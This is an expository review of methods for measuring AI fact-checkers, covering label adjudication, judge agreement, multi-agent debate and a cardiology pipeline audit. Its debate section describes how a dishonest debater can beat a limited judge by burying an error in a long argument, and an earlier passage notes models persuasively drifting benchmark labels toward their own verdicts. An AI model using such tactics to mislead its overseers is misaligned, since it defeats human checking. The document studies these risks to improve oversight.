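The experts didn't simply copy the models. The published percentages for the first audit imply that the expert was initially wrong and the model right on 40 hidden claims, and the experts corrected 32 of them. On another 23, the expert was initially right and the model wrong. The experts kept their answer on 19 of these and switched to the model's answer on four.

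The model and the label had both been wrong on 16 claims, and the experts corrected none of those, because a dispute starts only when the model disagrees with the label. Some of the improvement may come from reviewing the same claims a second, third and fourth time, with or without a model's help.

Huang and colleagues also estimated the effect of auditors having time for only some of the disputes. Settling a random quarter in each round would have brought final accuracy to 76.2%, while settling three-quarters would have brought it to 89.5%, nearly as good as settling them all.

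The bigger risk is that the labels drift towards verdicts that models argue for persuasively. Every change starts with a model's objection and adopts the model's verdict, so a model that writes persuasive reasons, or searches the same sources as the auditor, can shift the labels towards the verdicts it tends to give. Huang's group acknowledge this risk, which matters more because they plan to use mainly model auditors in future. Their safeguard is to bring experts back once revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, or about 31 labels in the test set. They also keep measuring accuracy on the hidden claims, but those are mostly planted errors and won't reveal drift on other kinds of claims.

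Drift in the labels could already affect the published ranking. DeepFact-Eval, the group's own checker, agrees with 83.4% of the final labels when run with GPT-4.1, versus 69.1% for its closest rival. In two of the three rounds, the experts had revised those labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments. The rival never got to dispute a label, because the group lets a new model do so only if it beats the current benchmark on the hidden claims. Disputing labels doesn't guarantee a high score, since SmolAgents also did so and reached only 68.8%, but a fairer comparison would let every checker dispute the labels before any checker is scored.

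The group also applied DeepFact-Eval to older benchmarks and reviewed only the cases in which it disagreed with the labels. Its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. Those benchmarks evidently contain doubtful labels. But this kind of review can only raise a checker's score, because it skips cases in which the checker and the label are both wrong.

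### False alarms that turned out to be real errors

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) checked whether apparent false alarms in a planted-error test were correct challenges to errors that nobody had planted.

For each question, a model changed one fact everywhere it appeared in the supporting passages, such as changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models also judged the answers, comparing each one with the original passages and flagging any factual error.

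In a separate step, GPT-5.4 was given the planted change and labelled whether each answer had adopted it. A judge's flag counted as a false alarm if the answer had not adopted the change. By this rule, the judges made 1,139 correct flags and 209 false alarms, a precision of 84%.

A human reviewer then examined 25 of the apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different real error, in two the answer had adopted the planted change after all, and one was unclear. One answer discussed how changes at the SEC, the American securities regulator, had affected lease reporting. It avoided the planted change but credited the SEC with the effects of an accounting standard from a different body, the FASB. The judge was right to object, but the objection was counted as a false alarm because the label covered only the planted change.

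The judges' true precision could still have been below 100%. Even in a random sample, finding no false alarms among 25 flags would be consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 12%. This sample wasn't random, because Selvam and Ghosh built a queue of 153 cases with at most 12 from each combination of answer type, judge and answering model, which gives unusual combinations more weight. One person reviewed the first 88 cases, including the 25 flags. Selvam and Ghosh present the review as a way to find out why the flags occurred, not how often judges raise false alarms.

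The result also depends on a strict rule for judging answers. In 176 of the 209 apparent false alarms, the writer had refused to answer, called the evidence insufficient or pointed out a conflict in it. Such a response may be reasonable given the altered passages the writer saw, but wrong given the originals. Under a more lenient rule, some of those flags could count as a by-product of the experiment.

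Errors that labellers overlook affect measured precision much more in *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026). Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and split them into short sections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers labelled the sections first. Among the sections that several people had read and all agreed made a claim, the labellers unanimously found an error in only six and disagreed about 402.

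GPT-5, acting as a judge, flagged another 389 sections in which no first-pass annotator had found an error. Cecil and Freedman sent these to adjudicators along with the 402 disputed sections and 43 others, 834 in all. The medical experts found errors in 692 of them, found none in 120, and split on 22. A separate group of trained fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, found errors in 596, found none in 172, and split on 66.

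The study gives no separate result for the 389 sections that only GPT-5 flagged, but its other counts imply a minimum number of confirmed flags. GPT-5 flagged 592 sections in the pool, and the medical experts rejected about 62 of those flags. Even if all 62 were among the 389, the experts confirmed the other 327, or 84%. The same calculation for the fact-checkers gives a minimum of 311, or 80%.

GPT-5 had a precision of 2% when measured against the sections on which the first annotators all agreed, and 90% after adjudication, although its output hadn't changed. Anyone relying on the first labels would have rejected a useful checker. The first annotators had done badly, with a recall of 21% by the medical experts' verdicts. The medical professionals among them caught only 12% of the errors, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. This comparison is loose because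 the groups read different sections, but the professionals were also the only group that didn't have to look anything up.

The 90% should not be taken at face value, because the adjudicators saw the comments of whoever had flagged the section, including GPT-5. Before reading the comments, the medical experts found errors in 65% of cases. If they had found no error or needed more research, the form then asked them to judge the section again, "Assuming the comments are correct". Another 20% were labelled as errors at this step. A wrong but convincing comment would have produced a wrong label, so the 65% is the safer figure.

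The definition of an error also widened during annotation. Cecil and Freedman told the first annotators that they didn't need to verify references, but told the medical experts that a reference to a non-existent publication could count as a minor error. Some of the errors the first group "missed" were therefore outside its task.

The medical experts judged that about 40% of the sections contained errors, partly because the researchers had told GPT-4.1 to insert an error in 140 of the responses. If only 3% of sections contained errors, GPT-5's precision would be below 30% at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

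Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, a medical dataset that other researchers had labelled. Medical experts confirmed errors in 51 of 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original labels treated as correct. Some of those errors had little to do with medicine, so the dataset's creators may not have meant to count them.

### Why agreement is not proof

Researchers often support their labels by reporting how often two labellers agree, but agreement can be high even when the labels carry little information. Two medical experts judged the same 114 sections from Cecil and Freedman's pool and agreed on 92 of them, or 81%. But they answered "error" about 89% of the time, and two people giving that answer at random at the same rate would agree on 80%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

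When errors are rare, two labellers can agree on most claims by chance. If each marks a random 3% of claims as errors, they will agree on about 94% of the claims, nearly always because both accepted them.

Labellers can also agree because one defers to the other. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, people who specialised in a slightly different subject from the report's often adopted the main annotator's judgement. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

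Models that judge separately can't defer to each other, but they may share blind spots or disagree widely. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five models judge the output of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They compared two versions of the coach, one based on Qwen3-8B and one on Granite-4.1-8B, both small models, using 200 responses from each. The judges flagged a response if it presented something invented or unsupported as fact.

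| Judge | Qwen3-8B responses flagged | Granite-4.1-8B responses flagged | Flags no other judge shared | Flags another judge confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39% | 21.5% | 39 | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20% | 17% | 15 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% | 15.5% | 8 | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 14% | 11.5% | 2 | 96% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3 | 81% |

The rates run from 3.5% to 39%, mostly because of differences between judges rather than between coaches. On the same 200 Qwen3-8B responses, one judge flagged nearly nine times as many responses as another. If a single judge labeled the errors, the choice of judge would largely determine the measured prevalence of errors and, with it, any challenger's measured precision and recall.

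A flag counts as confirmed if any one of four other judges shares it, which will often happen by chance. If the judges had flagged independently at their actual rates, another judge would still have confirmed about 44% of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags and 55% of Gemma's. The real confirmation rates are well above that, so the judges were responding to something in common, which could be real errors or a shared misunderstanding.

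No dental expert graded the responses, so nobody knows whether GPT-6.1 Sol's 39 unshared flags are false alarms or errors that the other four judges missed. A majority vote would label all 39 as false alarms. The medical study suggests that would be a mistake, since most of the flags that only GPT-5 raised there were correct. DeShong and colleagues call such flags uncorroborated and plan to include them in an expert review, which seems the right approach. They also point out that judges can agree and still be inaccurate.

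An expert review should also sample the responses that no judge flagged, since errors that every judge missed leave no disagreement to investigate.

### Do reviewers miss errors because they are rare?

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects, somewhat as a baggage screener looks for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner.

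If this low-prevalence effect also applies to reading, labellers will do worst on the everyday answers that a challenger is meant to check. The effect would also make recall estimates based on a sample of accepted claims less reliable. A reviewer who reads 160 claims containing one error may well miss it, and the challenger's estimated recall will then be too high.

The medical study fits this pattern. Its first annotators read every section and were told to expect most to be accurate. They missed about four in five of the errors that medical experts later confirmed. The adjudicators read only suspicious sections and found errors in most of them. But they also had comments pointing to the suspected error, which could explain the difference even if rarity had no effect.

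*DeepFact* shows that labellers can miss many errors even when errors are common. About 41% of the claims its experts read were unsupported, including some errors planted as a test, and the experts missed at least a quarter of the planted ones. Difficulty and fatigue may therefore matter more than rarity. In the pilot, annotators' attention declined as they worked through a long report.

A proper test would give the same claims to similar reviewers and vary only the share of errors. Neither study did this, and no published experiment seems to have done it with people reviewing AI output. Such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could mix the same known errors into a short batch of correct claims for one group and a long batch for another, then compare how many errors each group caught.

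Hidden test claims are currently the best check on labellers, but their share of the batch matters. If they make up a quarter of it and most of them are false, labellers will get used to finding errors. Their recall on the hidden claims may then be higher than it would be on ordinary text.

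## Whether opposing agents catch more errors than one checker

Most published tests use a single checker that reads a claim and gives a verdict. Some systems instead have one agent defend the claim, another attack it and a third decide between them. These systems often score higher than a single checker, but they also make many more calls to a model and may read more evidence. Either difference, rather than the opposition between agents, could explain the higher scores, and few researchers have ruled out both.

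### Why an opponent might help

A judge who can't check a whole argument may still be able to check one step. Irving and colleagues proposed a debate scheme based on this idea in 2018. One agent defends an answer, the other points to the step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. If the answer is false, at least one step behind it must be false, so an opponent that finds that step wins. An agent trained to win such debates would do best by giving true answers.

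Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealised debate, where both agents play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. Without an opposing agent, the same judge can settle only problems in the class NP, where one short proof is enough to confirm an answer. Mathematicians believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images. Two agents saw a whole handwritten digit and argued about what it was by revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the classifier named the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The gain comes from better evidence as well as from opposition, because the agents chose which pixels the classifier saw.

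The scheme needs an opponent that can find the flaw and a judge that recognises it once the opponent points to it. Both will probably happen with an error like 175 beats per minute, since the opponent only has to quote the guideline passage that gives 170. The opponent has no such passage to quote when the source doesn't contain the claim at all. But a designer can require the defender to quote the passage that supposedly supports the claim, which gives the opponent something specific to dispute.

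True claims are a harder case for the theory. Irving's group assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but when the claim is true, the opponent is the one arguing for a falsehood. If 97 claims in 100 are true, the opponent is nearly always doing this, and the number of false alarms depends on how well the defender and the judge resist bad objections. The theory also assumes agents trained to win, whereas most challenger agents are only prompted to take a side.

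### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, describe how a dishonest debater can win by giving a long argument that contains an error neither debater can find. If one of the argument's 100 steps is wrong and the opponent has to guess which one to dispute, it has a 1% chance of choosing the faulty step. The judge will therefore nearly always examine a sound step and side with the dishonest debater.

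The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument that is too long to check, because honest arguments can be just as long and look the same.

A single date or threshold rarely depends on 100 steps. The problem is more likely to affect claims that summarise a body of research, such as that most trials favour one drug. An opponent may rightly suspect such a claim but have no single sentence to quote against it.

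Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One agent, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to name the false one. The prover then disputes one of those probabilities, and the agents repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge the remaining claim. The researchers prove that an honest agent can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

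The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the conclusion. A long chain in which every step must hold breaks this assumption. If each of 100 independent steps is 99% likely, the whole chain has a 37% chance of being right, but at 99.9% per step the chance is 90%. The estimator would need to distinguish 99% from 99.9% to reach the right verdict. An argument with several separate lines of evidence is more stable because its conclusion can still hold if one of them is wrong.

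### When agents only trade opinions

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that discussion improves answers. In its model, each agent assigns a probability to each possible answer, states one answer drawn at random according to those probabilities, and then gives more weight to the answers it hears from the other agents.

Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, so it is right 60% of the time. It then hears from a second agent that is equally reliable. If the second agent is right, the first agent's belief in the right answer becomes 7/11, and if not, it becomes 6/11. The average is

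0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

Listening to the other agent has therefore not changed the expected chance of a right answer. A majority vote over several agents can still help. In Choi and colleagues' experiments on seven benchmarks, voting alone explained most of the gain that other researchers had credited to debate.

The model assumes that agents are equally reliable and that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. An opponent that quotes the guideline should break the second assumption, because a real quotation should persuade more agents than a mistaken one. Choi and colleagues improved debate by biasing the agents' updates towards corrections. Their result counts against debate between agents that exchange only opinions, but applies much less to agents that find new evidence. It also doesn't rule out that discussion makes answers worse, since models sometimes accept mistaken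 objections.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

A second checker can add only errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they miss exactly the same errors, they both miss 40%, and the second checker adds nothing. For two checkers that each miss a share m of errors, with a correlation of ρ between their misses,

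share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28%.

The checkers' false alarms combine too. The table assumes that each checker has a false-alarm rate of 5%, that 3% of claims are errors, and that false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses. Each checker alone would have a recall of 60% and a precision of 27%.

| Correlation between the checkers | Recall if either may challenge | Precision if either may challenge | Recall if both must agree | Precision if both must agree |
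|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 84% | 21% | 36% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 23% | 48% | 36% |
| 1 (identical) | 60% | 27% | 60% | 27% |

Letting either checker challenge a claim raises recall but lowers precision. Requiring both to agree on a challenge triples precision if the checkers are independent, which is very useful when errors are rare, but most of that gain is lost when the correlation between them is 0.5.

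The measured correlations between models' errors aren't encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. However, the 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models get the same question wrong, and the models were answering questions, not checking claims.

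Jain and colleagues' study of comments on student programs provides more direct evidence, though it concerns code. The best of their 14 judges missed 46.5% of the invalid comments, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 12% would have got past all of them, even if each of the other 13 had missed 90%.

The agents' errors are likely to be most correlated when one model fills every role. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes this in competition mathematics, where the same model often writes and grades a solution. Repeated revision can then converge on a wrong solution that is consistent enough for the grader to dismiss its fatal flaws as minor errors.

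Copies of a model make less similar claims when they are given different instructions. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) ran an Advocate and a Skeptic on the same model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, and measured how similar their claims were on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity was 0.918 when both agents had the same kind of prompt and 0.852 when they had opposing ones. This score doesn't measure how independently the agents miss errors, because they can use different words and still overlook the same error.

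### A large gain in mathematics

The best result for a panel of arguing agents comes from mathematics. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single GPT-5.2 judge with five agents running on the same model. Both judged 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems, with one correct answer and two or three wrong ones for each problem.

One agent checked the algebra, another checked whether the theorems applied, and another solved the problem independently. The remaining two looked at boundary cases and tested the result numerically or symbolically. For up to five rounds, each agent had to answer an opposing claim and carry out a new check. The system accepted an answer only if at least three agents found positive support for it, rather than just failing to find a flaw.

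The table gives averages over three runs, treating a rejected answer as a challenge.

| | Single judge | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Recall of wrong answers | 82% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 48% | 36% |
| Precision if 5% of answers were wrong | 8% | 12% |

The five agents caught more wrong answers and rejected fewer correct ones, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong. A stricter threshold alone would have caught more wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. The evidence is stronger for the improvement on wrong answers, because the improvement on correct ones amounts to about seven problems, and repeating the runs didn't add new problems.

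Cheng and colleagues report that precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, rose from 55.1% to 92.5%. However, the agents still rejected 36% of correct answers. Most of their rejections were still right because about 70% of the answers in the test were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, seven in eight rejections would have been mistaken.

The single judge was also a weak baseline. It was right about 73% of the time, while rejecting everything would have scored 70%. It ran at low reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have narrowed the gap.

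The five agents used up to 25 calls for each answer, compared with one for the single judge, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the gain reflects both the exchange and the extra calls. If the single judge gave five independent verdicts on each answer and accepted it if at least three were favorable, a rough calculation suggests it would accept about six wrong answers, down from 24.7, but still reject about 27 of the 58 correct ones. Simple voting could therefore account for most of the drop in accepted wrong answers but almost none of the drop in rejected correct ones. Voting would probably achieve less in practice, because repeated verdicts from one model tend to share mistakes.

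In *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, Sun, Xu and colleagues tried to separate these causes in a system called AEGIS-D. Their experiment appears to be the same one as the VeRA comparison, because the two share the same numbers of answers and problems, the same two precision figures and three authors, so it shouldn't count as a second success. The paper adds a test that switches two features on and off in all four combinations. After allowing for repeated checking, the researchers found that most of the remaining fall in accepted wrong answers came from giving the agents different roles and requiring positive support before accepting an answer.

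Neither feature requires agents to argue with each other. A designer could give five checkers different tasks, keep them apart and count how many found support. Requiring positive support would also work differently for factual claims. A mathematician can, in principle, confirm a correct answer from the problem alone, but documents leave out many true claims. Rejecting those claims would be a false alarm unless the task is to accept only what the documents support.

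### What opposition adds on factual claims

The gains are smaller on factual claims. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) describes CARP, a system with a support team and a refutation team. CARP splits a claim into parts, searches Wikipedia and gives both teams the same documents. Each team makes its case, reads the other's and may change its position if it explains why. A moderator then decides. People wrote the claims in both datasets used, HOVER and FEVEROUS, so the results apply only indirectly to text from a model.

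Lo and colleagues measured what the teams contributed by removing them and having the models classify claims as true or false from the same documents and plan. They ran the test on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, and scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| Claims | Full system | Without opposing teams | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER, two documents needed | 74.56 | 72.38 | 2.18 |
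| HOVER, three documents needed | 65.48 | 64.03 | 1.45 |
| HOVER, four documents needed | 62.83 | 60.17 | 2.66 |
| FEVEROUS | 71.32 | 68.17 | 3.15 |

This is one of the fairer comparisons available because both versions had the same evidence, but they didn't have the same compute. The full system made about 34 to 58 calls per claim, and removing the teams cut some of those calls without replacing them. Lo's group also ran each version only once. With 1,835 claims, a score near 65 has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the 1.45-point loss could be due to chance, although that is less likely given that the score fell on all four sets.

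In CARP, better preparation helped more than opposing teams did. Before searching, CARP replaces vague phrases such as "the same movie" with the names of the people and things involved. Skipping this step lowered the score by 2.67 to 5.20 points, and on every set the drop was larger than the one from removing the teams. Replacing the multi-step search with a simple one lowered the score by 4.53 points on claims that needed four documents.

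Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) ran the other main test on factual claims in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*. They built a system called PROCLAIM, modelled on a courtroom, and tested it on 120 claims about COVID-19 from a public dataset. A Plaintiff argues for the claim and a Defense argues against it, and both can search medical abstracts for new evidence in each round. The two agents then swap sides and argue the case again. Three judges, each running on a different model, read both debates and vote.

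| System | Correct verdicts | Pieces of evidence per claim | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call to GPT-5-mini, with search | 85.8% | 19.3 | not reported |
| Full courtroom | 81.7% | 67.5 | 210,900 |
| Single call to DeepSeek-V3.2, with search | 80.0% | 18.5 | not reported |
| Courtroom with one judge | 78.3% | 68.8 | 195,900 |
| Courtroom without swapping sides | 77.5% | 54.0 | 147,300 |
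| Courtroom without new searches | 74.2% | 37.5 | 188,900 |
| Plain two-agent debate | 71.7% | 5.0 or 12.1 | 18,900 |

The single call to GPT-5-mini was more accurate than the courtroom, in which the same model played the Plaintiff, and it read less than a third of the evidence. The difference is only five claims, so it could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that a user gains accuracy by paying for the courtroom. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the courtroom leaves a record of its reasoning, which a single call lacks, and that its potential accuracy is 95.8%. That figure counts a claim as correct if any of three runs got it right, and a user can't tell which run to trust without already knowing the answer.

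Chowdhury's group emphasise that the courtroom beat plain debate by ten points, but plain debate had far less evidence (their two tables give different amounts) and less than a tenth of the tokens. The courtroom scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0% in its three runs, a wider spread than the ten-point advantage.

Removing parts of the courtroom doesn't isolate their effects very well either. Without the swap, the agents argued for about half as many rounds and collected a fifth less evidence. The version without new searches also limited debates to three rounds instead of ten. Replacing three judges with one is a cleaner test because the evidence stayed about the same, but the 3.3-point loss amounts to only four claims.

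Without new searches, the judges' agreement beyond chance rose from 0.468 to 0.599, while their accuracy fell by 7.5 points. This fits Choi and colleagues' model, in which discussion alone brings no expected gain and any improvement has to come from elsewhere, such as new evidence. It is also a reason not to treat the judges' agreement as a sign that they are right.

In Eze's test, a single critic and a three-agent system examined 40 research hypotheses against published abstracts. The three agents marked 22.0% of claims as contested, and the single critic marked 20.1%. An automatic check found that 21.7% of the three agents' evidence links were poorly grounded, compared with 25.9% of the critic's, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.61). Nobody had labelled the claims as right or wrong, so the test can't show which system caught more errors. The three-agent system used about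 eight calls per hypothesis, while the critic read each one in a single pass.

### Which way doubt falls

When opposing agents disagree and the evidence is inconclusive, the system needs a default verdict, and published systems use opposite ones. CARP treats a claim without conclusive support as refuted, while PROCLAIM treats an inconclusive verdict as support for the claim, by analogy with the presumption of innocence. In a challenger, CARP's rule would raise both recall and false alarms, and PROCLAIM's would lower both.

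When Lo and colleagues ran CARP without documents, so that the models had to rely on memory, adding a second model lowered the scores. GPT-4o scored 71.74 alone on two-document claims but 68.86 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and adding Claude lowered the score on the other three sets by about three to four points. They found that the moderator tended to call a claim refuted when the models disagreed, so the system rejected more true claims. With documents to read, the same pair usually did slightly better than either model alone.

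All three judges in PROCLAIM also returned "refuted" or "inconclusive" too often, and DeepSeek-R1 was particularly prone to refuting true claims. Counting inconclusive verdicts as support hides some of this tendency to object.

A balanced test understates how much false alarms lower precision when errors are rare. HOVER's 4,000 test claims are split evenly between supported and unsupported ones, and PROCLAIM's nearly identical accuracy and macro-F1 suggest a similar balance. Neither study reports precision at a lower share of errors. If 3% of claims were false and PROCLAIM were right on 81.7% of both true and false claims, only about 12% of the claims it flagged as false would be false (its precision). GPT-5-mini alone, at 85.8% on both, would reach about 16%.

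### Telling a good objection from a bad one

If an opposing agent raises many false alarms, it would be useful to spot its weak objections. The probability that the model assigns to each word it writes might help identify them. Keramati and colleagues tested this on debates about essay scores, in which GPT-4o-mini argued for and against a score, and GPT-5-mini judged the reasoning and marked serious failures such as invented evidence.

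These word probabilities identified serious failures fairly well in the supporting agent's arguments (AUROC 0.804) but much less well in the critic's (0.634). Both figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the one that performed best.

One explanation from Keramati's group is that a critic has more possible things to say, so its wording is less predictable even when it is right. If this also holds for factual claims, a designer can't rely on a challenger's word probabilities to filter out its false alarms. In a planned test on factual questions, which it has not yet reported, the group will look for cases where the agents reason well but the final answer is still wrong. Such cases would suggest a fault in the agent that reads the debate rather than in the opponent.

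Chowdhury's group noticed another possible warning sign. In PROCLAIM, each side scores its own performance after every round, and those scores fluctuated more in cases that ended with a wrong verdict. The comparison uses about ten example debates for each type of outcome, so the pattern would need testing on new claims before anyone used it to decide which verdicts a person should review.

### Giving the single checker the same budget

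*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of exchanging arguments from the effect of the extra computation that comes with it. The study runs groups of agents for three rounds under three conditions. The agents either read each other's arguments, read random noise instead, or work alone and correct their own answers. Since all three conditions give the agents further attempts, better results with real arguments would be evidence that the arguments themselves help.

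The study's conclusion is that agents correcting themselves in isolation do better than copies of one model debating without guidance. The tasks were mathematics, logic and university-level questions in subjects such as physics and accounting, so the result may not carry over to claims that agents can look up. The study also provides little evidence about agents with clearly opposed roles or about panels of different models.

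A fair test on factual claims would use the same design with documents. Researchers would keep the evidence and the number of tokens the same, then compare one checker that reasons for longer, several that vote without talking to each other, and several that argue. Some of the voting checkers should have opposing instructions, to separate the effect of the role from the effect of the conversation. Two more conditions could let the checkers search, one with arguing and one without, with the same number of searches in each.

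The comparison should also let every system flag the same number of claims for review, such as the 50 most suspicious in every 1,000, so that no system scores better just by flagging more.

None of the tests on factual claims is nearly large enough to reliably detect a rise in recall from 60% to 70%. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 360 genuine errors if the two systems' misses were unrelated, which means labelling about 12,000 claims if 3% of claims contain errors. Fewer would be enough if the systems tend to miss the same errors, because the comparison depends only on errors that one system catches and the other misses.

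## Claim-by-claim audits of whole pipelines

Most tests give a checker a finished claim and score its verdict, but in a full pipeline a mistake at any stage can undo good work at another. Seeing how these mistakes add up requires following individual claims from the first draft to the final answer, as Masimov and colleagues did in the cardiology study that produced the error of 175 instead of 170.

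### Twelve checks for every question

The study's 160 questions cover four European guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. A hundred describe a patient, using details from published case reports, and the other 60 ask directly for a threshold or criterion. Half of all the questions are about the newest guideline, on heart-valve disease, because a model is likely to repeat numbers from the previous edition. Errors are therefore probably more common in this set than in answers about settled topics.

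In each of three runs, GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer to every question, and GPT-4.1-mini split it into claims. GPT-4.1-mini then checked the same claims under four search settings:

- **Coarse:** each table in the guidelines is one passage.
- **Atomic:** each recommendation in a table is its own passage, which roughly doubles the number of passages, from 525 to 1,035.
- **Atomic, right guideline:** the search covers only the guideline that the question came from.
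- **Atomic, right section:** the search covers only the relevant sections of that guideline.

This makes 160 × 3 × 4 = 1,920 checks, each ending in a final answer. Within each run, all four settings started from the same claims, so differences in the writing can't explain differences between their first verdicts.

### What the 606 challenges turned out to be

The checker disputed 606 claims on its first pass, counting a claim again each time it was disputed in another run or setting. The audit labelled 284 of these genuine errors, meaning they contradicted the guideline records. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong to dispute them. The rest were the 50 claims that another medical source supports and the 37 that follow a different edition.

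| Search setting | Claims challenged | Genuine errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Atomic | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Atomic, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Atomic, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

Masimov and colleagues conclude that someone who trusted the checker would count roughly twice as many errors as it actually found. The checker's overall precision is 47%, or 53% if claims from a different edition also count as errors.

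They also conclude that searching only the right section works best. The evidence for that is weaker, because the six-percentage-point gap between the best and worst settings is no larger than its standard error. The researchers also knew the right section for each question because they had written the questions from those sections. A doctor consulting one chapter could specify the section, but a general chatbot would have to guess it.

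The 606 challenges concern only 160 distinct claims, because the checker often disputed the same claim in several settings or runs. Of these claims, 59 (37%) were genuine errors. Counting repeats, about 47% of the challenges were right, because the average genuine error drew nearly five challenges and the average checker mistake drew about three. A person reading the output of one check would also find about 47% of the challenges right. Because there are only 160 distinct claims, that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 55%.

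The labels may also make the checker look worse than it was. The study's internist reviewed all 62 distinct claims provisionally labelled as genuine errors and moved three to another category. Masimov and colleagues describe no such review of the claims labelled as checker mistakes, so a genuine error put in that group by accident would have stayed there.

When GPT-5.4 later judged the same claims, it also refuted 113 of the 235 that the checker had apparently flagged by mistake. If all 113 contained genuine errors, the checker's precision would be 66%. They probably don't all contain errors, because GPT-5.4 read the same passages under the same instructions and could have been misled in the same way. But medical experts confirmed most of the apparent false alarms in Cecil and Freedman's study, so an expert should read these 113 claims too. Masimov's group list them as cases to re-examine.

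### How many errors the checker accepted

In a blind review of 100 claims that the checker had marked as supported, the internist found five errors. Two were the answers that gave 175 beats per minute. A third claim added genotypes to the group of patients for whom exercise is low-risk. A fourth gave a blood-pressure target that left out 130, which the guideline's range includes. The fifth presented a Class IIa recommendation, which means doctors should consider a treatment, as the stronger Class I.

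The sample deliberately included a disproportionate share of claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. After weighting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Among 14,274 accepted claims, that would be 452 missed errors, with an interval from 95 to 963.

They don't compute the checker's overall recall, but we can estimate it from their counts if the 606 and the 14,274 cover the same checks. The two counts add up to 14,880 claims, or 7.75 for each of the 1,920 checks. That is plausible for a first pass over answers of six or seven sentences, excluding claims about the individual patient. Both totals appear to count a claim once for each setting that checked it, which doesn't affect the ratios.

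The rates below are calculated from the published counts, with the 284 genuine errors as hits and the other 322 challenges as false alarms. The researchers do not report these rates.

| | If 95 errors were missed | If 452 were missed | If 963 were missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75% | 39% | 23% |
| Prevalence | 2.5% | 5% | 8.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Masimov's group doesn't say whether the 14,274 includes claims the checker marked "unverifiable", and the internist read none of those. If unverifiable claims are wrong at least as often as supported ones, the true number of misses is higher than 452 and recall is below 39%, whether or not the 14,274 includes them.

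The recall calculation also uses slightly different standards for challenged and accepted claims. The audit compared challenged claims with the guideline records, while the internist judged accepted claims on clinical correctness, so she may have counted a number from an old edition as wrong. Counting the 37 edition mismatches as hits would raise recall only to about 42%.

About half of the checker's challenges were mistaken (47% precision), mainly because about 95% of the claims it read were acceptable. It disputed few acceptable claims, and was about 17 times as likely to dispute a genuine error as an acceptable claim. Its larger weakness was probably recall, since on the central estimate it missed three in five errors.

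### Adding a second checker
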